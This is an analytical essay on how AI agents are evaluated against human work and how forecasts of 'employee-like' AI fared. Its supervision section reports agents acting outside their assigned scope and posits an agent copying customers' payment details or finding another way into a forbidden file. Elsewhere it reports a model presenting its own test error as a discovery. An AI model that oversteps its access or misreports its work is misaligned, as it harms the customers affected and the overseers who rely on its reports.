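The same work can pass or fail depending on how it is judged. METR (2026) asked four programmers to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for three open-source programs. The programmers maintain these programs and normally decide which changes to accept. The agents were attempting repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which scores each attempt with automated tests.

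Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each agent's approval rate by that figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The Decoder reports that about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program and some didn't fix the original fault. According to daily.dev's summary, the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. In the shop, an agent might fix the double discount by adding a special case for every product on sale. The test would pass, but the developer would have to update these special cases before each new sale.

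A maintainer's comment might have been enough for the agents to fix many of the rejected changes, although writing it would have counted as human help. *Study Finds Half of AI-Generated SWE-bench Pull Requests Would Not Be Merged*, by mustaphah, relays METR's caution that the agents, unlike human programmers, couldn't revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

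Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, so a different but correct solution fails. A test for an online shop might require the words "10% summer discount" and reject a page that shows the right price beside "summer sale: 10% off". An automated score may therefore be too high for some agents and too low for others, and a person has to read the failures to tell which.

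An AI judge can be too lenient with agents newer than the ones used to calibrate it. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its scores matched people's scores for older agents. When it was tested on newer agents, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

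One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to see this, and agents are still poor at using such programs.

This adds to the doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on their own work, which also rely on AI judges. The error in those figures could be much smaller, though, because the judges assess mostly technical work, which may be easier for an AI to check than a bathroom.

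Scoring with partial credit can make unfinished work look nearly done. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

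GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows why the unmet 35% of requirements matters. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported this as an important discovery about the models. Much of the work may have been sound, but a reader who trusted the conclusion would have been worse off than one who had no report. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the models met mostly the easier requirements, so meeting 65% of them probably means doing less than 65% of the work.

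In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that all six models in the latest round still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

Comparisons are even harder when models are scored in different ways. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, one model's published score is 20.6%, counting only tasks completed in full, and another's is 72.6%, with partial credit. These figures don't show which model is better or how much partial credit adds to a score.

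The value of partial credit depends on the work. An editor may save a morning if a draft article meets two-thirds of her requirements, but a shop may be unable to take payments if its payment system meets only two-thirds of what it needs.

### Why a capable agent may still need supervision

An agent that does better work may still exceed its authority. In 2026 several laboratories reported that their agents had acted outside their assigned scope. In September of that year, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its scope in internal tests.

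An agent that can usually finish a task without supervision shouldn't necessarily be trusted to do so, because trust also depends on the worst thing it might do. Suppose the shop's agent completes 99 repairs perfectly, but on the hundredth it copies customers' payment details to a place where it can test with them more easily. Even if it finishes that repair, the developer would be right to stop using it unsupervised, because 99 good repairs don't make up for a leak of customers' data.

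Greater ability can make this worse. A weak agent that lacks access to a file fails, while a stronger one may find another way in. If nobody thought to forbid that route, the agent has to infer that the missing access meant it should stay out of the file. An employee usually understands this and also knows she could lose her job for ignoring it. An agent faces no such penalty, and the people who deployed it bear the consequences.

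Rare breaches are also hard to rule out by testing, even for an agent that never commits them. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in 10,000 runs. A company that starts a thousand runs a day should expect a breach about every ten days. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need to observe about 30,000 independent runs without a breach. Even then, the result would apply only to work like that in the test.

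Companies need less trust in an agent if they limit the damage it can do. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees. The agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone, and in one of the four runs the employees actually exchanged the goods. The worst likely outcome was a bad bargain among colleagues. The same agents would need much closer supervision to negotiate a shop's contract with its payment provider, even if the negotiation were no harder.

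People exceed their authority too, and businesses already manage this with spending limits, second signatures and audits. These controls should also work on agents, provided the agent can't change the software that enforces them. But a shop that relies on these controls still doesn't trust the agent to act alone.

### Doing much of the work without replacing the worker

The best reply to this evidence is that employers can reorganise a job so that agents do the parts that are easy to separate and people do the rest, so they don't need an agent that can replace an employee.

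Suppose the shop has two developers who each work 40 hours a week. Each spends 25 hours on repairs and tests, and 15 on meetings, priorities and decisions about quality. Agents take over 20 of each developer's 25 hours, but each developer then spends 5 hours checking the results. Together they now need 50 hours a week instead of 80. The 30 hours saved equal three-quarters of a full-time job, even though the agents can't do all of either developer's job.

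Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, but its designers still decide what a graphic should communicate. Fable 5.1 did this badly when it had to design a graphic itself.

Many other workplaces seem to be doing the same. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults in the United States. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7.1% of respondents. The answers are people's own impressions, and handing a task to AI doesn't mean that anyone lost a job.

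Evidence on jobs themselves is harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since this sounds better than blaming weak sales, while others may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both profit from such projects, but the finding is consistent with people doing different work around the AI.

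How far reorganisation can go depends on how cleanly the work divides into tasks. Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and Epoch AI has done this for AI research, listing more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Such a list helps identify work to hand over, but adding up the ratings can overstate the share of the job that AI can do, because explaining a task to an agent and checking the result also take time. If the developer needs two hours to explain a repair that she could do herself in two hours, the shop gains nothing by giving it to an agent.

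Some separations also cause problems later. If agents do all the repairs, the developer may gradually forget what she needs to know about the checkout program to judge their work, and a new colleague may never learn it. The shop could prevent this by leaving some repairs to people, but then it would save less.

Even so, the share of projects that agents can finish alone probably understates how much of the work they can do. Fable 5's version of one freelance project, a redesigned engagement ring, looked much better than earlier models' attempts but had crudely rounded prongs. The Center for AI Safety says a client wouldn't accept it as finished work, so the project counts as a failure. A jeweller who started from that design and reshaped the prongs might finish well before one who started from nothing.

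## Forecasts that compare AI systems with employees, and how they turned out

A jeweller who reshapes an agent's rough design is using the agent as a source of drafts. Forecasters usually promise something closer to a colleague. The best-known comparisons come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and from the scenario AI 2027:

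| Comparison | Source and date | Deadline | Test supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drop-in remote worker" | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 | A description |
| Agents that "join the workforce" | Altman, January 2025 | End of 2025 | A material effect on companies' output |
| "Smart employee" | Amodei's description, in Anthropic's forecast of March 2025 | Early 2027 | A long description |
| AIs that "function more like employees" | AI 2027, April 2025 | Mid-2025 | A benchmark score in a footnote |
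| "Scatterbrained employee" | AI 2027, April 2025 | Early 2026 | Three benchmark scores in a footnote |
| "Virtual employees" | Anthropic's security chief, April 2025 | About April 2026 | A rough description |
| "Automated research intern" | OpenAI, October 2025 | September 2026 | Tasks of a few days, under human direction |

### Remote workers and virtual employees

Aschenbrenner's phrase comes from his essay *Situational Awareness*. "Drop-in" sets a high standard because it implies that a company could give the agent a person's job without changing the job. An owner who reorganises her shop so that agents do the repairs and people check them may save a lot of money, but the agents aren't drop-in workers because she had to change the jobs. Agents that finish about a sixth of freelance projects still fall well short of that standard.

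However, the deadline hasn't passed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little to do with remote workers.

Altman wrote that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes enormous progress in coding and research, but much weaker results with consumers. New browsers with built-in agents from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and a checkout service that OpenAI tested with Walmart did poorly. A fair reader could therefore judge Altman's forecast right for software teams but wrong for retailers. Because he said only that this might happen, even a year without any useful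 agents wouldn't have proved him wrong.

Whether the "virtual employees" prediction came true depends just as much on the definition. By spring 2026, researchers had given agents their own computers, email accounts and long-term memory, and the agent Luna was running a shop in San Francisco. The prediction came true roughly on time, at least in experiments, if a virtual employee is an agent with its own accounts and a continuing role. But Luna is a poor example of an agent that a company can rely on as it would on a person, because the staff had to remind it of its own attendance policy.

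### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's forecast is easier to judge because the company defined "intern." *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this goal. It defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

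The claim is plausible by that definition. Most successes on half-day tasks involved human help, but this doesn't count against the claim because the definition allows people to choose the task, direct the work and correct mistakes. But the definition doesn't set a minimum success rate, so an agent that completes one in ten three-day tasks arguably meets it.

Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's October figures for unaided success on shorter tasks gives a rough estimate of 17% for how often agents could complete a task of three working days alone. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that agents seldom finish work of this length without the human direction that the definition allows.

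According to Jungco, the original goal specified a level and a month, and OpenAI published the definition with its announcement a year later. A company that defines its target late can choose one it has already hit. OpenAI also judged the result by its own measurements. Still, the definition helps readers see what OpenAI isn't claiming. For example, it doesn't require the agent to learn on the job, which most employers would expect of a human intern.

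OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Croatian news report *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva* (Večernji list) says Altman described this as an internal goal that the company might miss completely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A company can sensibly set a goal that it has a one-in-three chance of reaching, so a missed goal is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a wrong prediction.

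### The employees in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. The copy Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the footnotes, which are much more exact than the story.

In the part on mid-2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the AIs of 2024 could follow specific instructions, such as turning bullet points into an email, but that in 2025, "AIs function more like employees." They explain that coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes to code on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days. A paragraph later, they call the agents unreliable in practice. The comparison is therefore mainly about how people hand work to agents and much less about how well agents do it, though a reader who saw only the quoted sentence would probably assume it meant both.

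AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's early 2026 model, Agent-1, as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it does badly at even simple long tasks, such as winning a video game it hasn't played before. This is a better comparison because it includes the agent's main weakness and the help it needs. It also fits Luna fairly well. But it doesn't specify whether the agent needs a reminder once a week or every ten minutes, which an employer would want to know.

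The footnotes contain these forecasts:

| Period | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, where a skilled non-expert scores about 70% |
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Early 2026 | 80% on OSWorld |
| Early 2026 | 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks |
| Early 2026 | 1.3 on RE-Bench, which the authors equate with top experts given eight hours |

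Only the SWE-bench forecast accompanies the passage about employees. The first OSWorld forecast accompanies the previous paragraph, which describes personal assistants that can order a burrito. SWE-bench Verified covers only a small part of a programmer's job, because each task starts with a written description of the fault and ends with automated tests. An agent could score 85% without being able to help find out what the marketing department wants.

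Agents had reached a score of 1.13 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That was slightly above the 1.1 that respondents to a forecasting survey had predicted, but some way below the 1.3 that AI 2027 predicted for a few months later.

The scenario's most exact job comparison is the "superhuman coder", which OpenBrain develops in March 2027. This AI can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Unlike the line about employees, this definition specifies which worker and which work the AI is compared with, and how fast and cheap it has to be.

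Later forecasts define their milestones by whether a company would rather give up AI or human workers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts an AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" if a company would rather have only such AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

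The shop's owner could ask herself the same question. If she had to give up either her two developers or every coding agent, she would presumably keep the developers. They can write code without agents, whereas the agents wouldn't know that the accountant needs the old payment system through the end of the month. This test is demanding and covers the whole job rather than a list of tasks. But no company faces this choice, so outsiders would have to take managers' word for the answer.

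### Did agents reach 65% and 85%?

Three assessments of the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts reached quite different conclusions. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found agents well short of both targets. In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the predictions accurate but a few weeks late. The following February, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow".

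| | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's forecast for mid-2025 | 65% | 85% |
| July assessment | 45.2% | 75% |
| October assessment | 62% on 29 September, 70% on 3 October | 82% on 29 September |
| Authors' review | not discussed in their post | 74.5% |

Part of the disagreement is about what "mid-2025" means in AI 2027. One co-author replied to the July assessment that the phrase meant the end of August, and admitted that the team had never made this clear.

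The October assessment also used OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original test. The two versions aren't interchangeable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. The corrections were probably necessary, since the original compared agents' answers with websites that had since changed. But because of them, nobody can say exactly how the later agents would have scored on the test the forecast referred to.

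Another difference is the number of attempts. The agent that scored 70% on OSWorld-Verified made ten attempts at each task and picked the best, and the 82% score on SWE-bench Verified also involved parallel attempts. The argument in the October assessment is that this is fair because benchmarks measure capability, not cost. A commenter objected that it might cost more than paying a person. The first argument seems right for a forecast about what agents can do, but the objection matters more in a comparison with employees, because no employer would pay ten developers to attempt the same repair if one could do it.

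The size of the forecast's error on SWE-bench depends on the starting point. The forecasters start from 72%, so the best score rose by 2.5 of the 13 points they expected, or about a fifth. The July assessment starts from about 65%, so the score rose by 10 of the 20 expected points, or half.

The SWE-bench forecast was wrong whichever of these choices one makes. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%, four months after the latest possible interpretation of the deadline. Forecasters in the survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% for the end of the year. The OSWorld forecast came true about a month late, if one accepts the corrected test and the ten attempts. It was made only five months before its deadline, so it took about a fifth longer than expected to come true.

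### How the authors graded themselves

The February review turned each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. It put the overall pace at about 0.65. At that rate, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of its takeoff in January 2027 would stretch to 32, and the takeoff would begin in late 2027. The authors expected it later, around mid-2028, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. In July 2026, they raised the pace to about 0.75.

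These averages depend on how one weights the predictions. The authors averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as they expected. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory they had intended, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one on the graph.

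The lowest grade, 0.17, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. Since then, the speedup had grown about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues considered the same part of the forecast too slow. They calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now he and all his colleagues expect one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a large change to base on one estimate for one company, especially as METR wouldn't be surprised if the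 true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that agents inside the company could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 had projected. Both findings may be correct. Researchers who give agents thousands of small jobs can speed up their research a great deal, even if the agents still can't do a long job reliably. The scenario's forecast about research would then hold up, but its comparison of agents with employees would not.

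The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. They graded the sentence about employees together with the rest of its paragraph, which they said "seems fairly accurate". Their evidence was that Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. They conceded that people hadn't given agents much work through Slack or Teams, but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct because people were using agents more and more autonomously.

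This evidence shows that programmers found agents worth paying for, but they also pay for editors and testing software, which aren't considered employees. The critic who wrote in August 2025 that no existing system functioned much like an employee could have accepted every fact in the review without changing his mind. The review's comparison with 2024 is a better argument. Agents were certainly more like employees than that year's chatbots, which is all that "more like" literally means in the sentence.

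Treating the scenario's dates as its authors' best guesses would also be unfair. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario came out. By January 2026, the team thought AI would probably not program autonomously until the early 2030s, Večernji list reports, and by November it had moved its forecasts forward again.

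These forecasts did reasonably well compared with others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had all expected too little progress. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

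### Turning a "smart employee" into a test

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from an essay by Amodei, who describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can autonomously do tasks that take hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary".

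In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen for the prediction to come true. He noted that Amodei's hours, days and weeks could refer either to how long a task takes a human or to how long the AI system runs. He also noted that Anthropic sounded more confident in its announcement, where it wrote "we expect" such systems, than in the document it submitted, where it wrote only that they "could emerge". Greenblatt assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%.

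He then replaced the description with three abilities that powerful AI should have:

- It can do AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- It can do virtually all the remote research work of any one company in most scientific fields, once it has the necessary background.
- It can do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

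If AI systems clearly have none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed. This reading is generous because it counts the whole first half of the year as "early 2027". Greenblatt gave the prediction a probability of about 6%.

A test in July 2027 comes too late for anyone who needs to prepare, so he also worked out what should happen on the way. He took AI 2027's sequence of events and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

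| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Agents complete most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | They complete most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | They complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | They do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | They do virtually all AI research and development |

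These are tasks inside an AI company, done without help. OpenAI's rate of 35% for half-day tasks in October 2026 falls short of even the March milestone. But Greenblatt assumed that an agent's horizon on a company's own engineering is about half its horizon in METR's tests. On that assumption, Claude Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours would correspond to at least eight hours on the company's own engineering, and the March milestone would have been met on time. The evidence on the later milestones is much less ambiguous. No published measurement comes close to tasks of many months, and as of August 2026, none of the work that Anthropic had measured was fully autonomous.

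Greenblatt's forecast was too cautious in one respect. He extended METR's trend and expected horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both in tests in March 2026, about nine months early. This is a reason to think 6% was somewhat low, but progress would still have to speed up enormously for powerful AI to arrive by July.

He had also written in advance how he would respond to such evidence. If agents were completing multi-week tasks by June 2026, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went roughly as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit its mistake and give its new prediction.

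### Which comparisons could be judged

Kokotajlo's team and its critic looked at the same agents in 2025 and disagreed about whether they functioned like employees. Nobody disputes that the best agents scored below 85% on SWE-bench Verified that summer. The benchmark forecast could be judged because it specified a result that the forecasters themselves would accept as a failure. Altman's remark about the workforce and the prediction of virtual employees specified no such result, so they could not be judged even when they fell due.

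Even a forecast that gives a number may not be possible to check, because the measure can stop working before the deadline. The trajectory behind AI 2027 implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's last published figure, for a model it tested in March, was just over three hours. The horizon would have to double about every seven weeks to reach three weeks in time, which seems very unlikely. But METR's suite has too few long tasks to confirm a three-week horizon even if an agent reached it.

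A forecast can also be easy to check but uninformative. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened by the deadline, and Anthropic put the share of its own code written by AI at over 80% in May 2026. Greenblatt also pointed out that Anthropic's staff had reported working only 20–40% faster at a time when Claude was probably already writing most of their code. The share of code that an AI writes is therefore weak evidence of whether it could do a programmer's job.

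AI companies hold some of the evidence needed to judge these forecasts. OpenAI defined its research intern, but only OpenAI can read the records of its agents' work. The superhuman coder is forecast for March 2027 and Anthropic's powerful AI by July 2027, and a company could develop either and keep it secret for a while. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence of powerful AI soon after it is developed, but the staff of AI companies will probably know first.

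## What a vague claim does to the credibility of a forecast

The staff of AI companies may be the first to know whether a forecast of powerful AI has come true, but everyone else has to decide beforehand how far to trust it. One sensible method is to check the forecast's earliest claims and trust the rest less if they fail. The critic who wrote in August 2025 that no AI functioned much like an employee was applying this method to AI 2027. The argument went roughly like this:

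1. AI 2027 has AIs functioning more like employees in 2025, but none did, except on the very simplest tasks, such as labelling. They needed far more supervision than any employee and were far less reliable.
2. The scenario's next model learns to write code and browse the web "autonomously", which rests on the same unstated assumption.
3. Nobody knew whether extensions of the existing systems could work autonomously.
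4. If the authors are wrong about that, they are probably wrong about the rest of their predictions too.

The critic added that an AI isn't as good as a person at something if it needs constant, close supervision and the person doesn't. This is right about whether the AI can replace the person, because if the shop's developer has to watch the agent throughout a repair, the shop still needs her. But if the agent takes forty minutes over a repair that would take her eight hours, it has saved her most of a day. Employees need supervision too, so a fair comparison would measure how much the agent and an employee each need for the same work. The critic gave no such measure, so the threshold for "functions very much like an employee" is no clearer in the critique than in the scenario.

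### The numbers behind the sentence

A reader who reposted the critique replied that the scenario's footnotes gave exact forecasts of scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. The critic answered that benchmark scores are often a poor guide to usefulness, because companies compete on them and a measure tends to get worse when people aim at it. Predicting faster AI research from a high SWE-bench Verified score also requires assuming that agents with high scores are much more useful to programmers and that this help speeds up research a lot. The critic thought the scenario hadn't justified either assumption.

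METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests, which supports the critic on the first assumption. Such reviews can also be used to estimate how useful models are, as can counts of the tasks that agents finish without help, although the commenter said there was no other way to do it.

Still, the critic's answer doesn't make the footnotes vague. A forecast of 85% can turn out wrong, as this one did, even if the score is a weak measure of usefulness. The authors risked being wrong, but about a much narrower claim than the one in the main text.

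Another exchange shows how a definition can help. AI 2027 says that by early 2026 its fictional company improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. The critic offered to bet any amount that coding assistants wouldn't put OpenAI 50% ahead of its competitors' pace. The commenter pointed to a collapsed section of the web page, which explains that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The critic admitted missing this and doubted the corrected claim too, but the two were now disagreeing about the same thing. The definition would have been more useful in the main text.

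### False, or too vague to be false?

In the main text, the critic calls the sentence about employees the scenario's first real prediction and says it has already failed. In a footnote, the critic considers that the sentence may be a metaphor, in which case it predicted nothing new, because coding assistants were already "like employees" in April 2025.

The critic offered the two charges as alternatives, so they don't contradict each other. But they can't both count against the forecast, because a sentence that predicts nothing can't be a failed prediction. The charges also damage a forecast in different ways.

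Suppose a reader gives AI 2027's general picture of progress a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that one of its early claims has a 90% chance of coming true if the picture is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If the claim comes true, the reader should raise the 50% to 75%, and if it fails, lower it to 12.5%. If the claim is so vague that people would judge it true whatever happened, the reader should stay at 50%.

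A vague claim gives readers no reason to trust a forecast, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the forecast is wrong. It becomes a problem when somebody counts it as a success. The scenario's self-assessment came close to this by grading the paragraph as fairly accurate.

Other informed readers also accepted the passage. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published but which represents only its author's views, responds to the scenario section by section. Its entire comment on mid-2025 is "Full agreement." A different reader considered the same passage plainly wrong, and each could defend their verdict by choosing how much "more like" an employee an AI had to be.

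The critic therefore has a stronger case that the claim is vague than that it is wrong. But the argument's last step requires the claim to be wrong, because only a wrong claim gives a reason to think that later claims are wrong too.

### From one error to the rest

Even if the claim about employees was wrong, the damage to the later predictions depends on how closely they are connected. Let A be the claim that agents can work autonomously by the time the scenario needs them, and let R be the rest of the scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. Then:

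P(R) = P(R|A) × P(A) + P(R|not A) × P(not A)

P(R|A) is the probability of R if A is true, and P(R|not A) is its probability if A is false. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.05, so R depends heavily on A. A reader who gives A a probability of 0.8 should give R a probability of 0.41. If bad news about agents lowers the probability of A to 0.3, the probability of R falls by more than half, to 0.185.

The values are only illustrative, but they show that the critic's step can be sound. They also show what it assumes, because a different P(R|not A) gives a very different result:

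| How the later claim depends on autonomy | P(R\|A) | P(R\|not A) | P(R) when P(A) = 0.8 | P(R) when P(A) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.185 |
| Partly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Not at all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AI 2027 contains claims of all three kinds. The prediction that a company will leave all its research to agents belongs in the first row, because a company can hardly do that if the agents need constant supervision. The prediction that AI will speed up research a good deal belongs in the second, because that could happen even if people had to supervise every agent. The forecasts of how much computing power companies would have by the end of 2025 are close to the third, because companies were building data centres whether or not agents could yet work alone.

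"Not A" also combines two very different possibilities, that autonomy comes late and that it never comes. Suppose R, at whatever date, has a probability of 0.5 if autonomy comes on time, 0.4 if it comes late and 0.05 if it never comes:

| | On time | Late | Never | P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad news | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.445 |
| After it, if it points to a delay | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.395 |
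| After it, if it points to a dead end | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

The reader has lost the same amount of confidence in the schedule in both lower rows, but a delay hardly changes the probability that the later events will eventually happen. This matters less to someone who needs to know whether they will happen in 2027, since for that purpose an event that happens late is about as bad as one that never happens.

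Agents weren't like employees in August 2025, but that could mean either a delay or a dead end. Most of the scenario's supporters expected some delay. The MIRI response puts the loss of human control mostly in 2028 instead of late 2027, and treats the difference as trivial.

It also explains why a scenario like this tends to be too fast. Choosing the most plausible next step each time leaves out wars, new regulations and other disruptions. At least one disruption is likely, even though any particular one is not, and most would slow progress more than a lucky breakthrough would speed it up. The prediction markets cited in the response showed the same pattern for artificial general intelligence. Their most likely date was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031.

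This is a fair defence of a missed date, but if every delay is treated as normal for a scenario, no delay can count against it. The authors would have to specify how late an event could be before they would conclude that their scenario was wrong.

A better argument for the critic's last step is that an error can reveal something about the forecasters. According to the critic, whenever the evidence left a question open, AI 2027 chose the answer that suited OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work, such as assuming that benchmarks were good measures and that their trends would continue. The critic considered the authors sincere but thought they relied on information that AI companies had an interest in spreading. If the critic is right, one overoptimistic prediction would be a reason to doubt others, even those with no causal connection to it.

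Another reader objected that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views for years before joining OpenAI, and had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to keep his integrity. This makes a financial motive unlikely, but people can be too optimistic without one. The scenario's record is better evidence of whether its forecasters were. General optimism should have made nearly all their forecasts too fast. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than they predicted, but computing power grew about as they expected, and by late 2026 they calculated that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario.

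The critic also argued that AI 2027's scenario is unlikely because it depends on many separate predictions coming true. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance, all ten happen only about 35% of the time. But each step's chance should be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. If the steps are as closely connected as the critic's other argument requires, early successes make later ones more likely, and the chance that all ten happen is well above 35%.

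### What vague forecasts cost

Intelligence analysts have struggled with vague forecasts for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes a March 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who belonged to the board that oversaw the report, had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

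People can agree on a vague phrase while disagreeing about what it forecasts. The "full agreement" about AIs in mid-2025 may have hidden some disagreement of this kind.

Kent and a colleague responded with a chart of five grades, in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. They had started with eleven grades but decided that their evidence couldn't justify that many. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but a lot of disagreement about other expressions, so readers are less likely to misunderstand some words than others.

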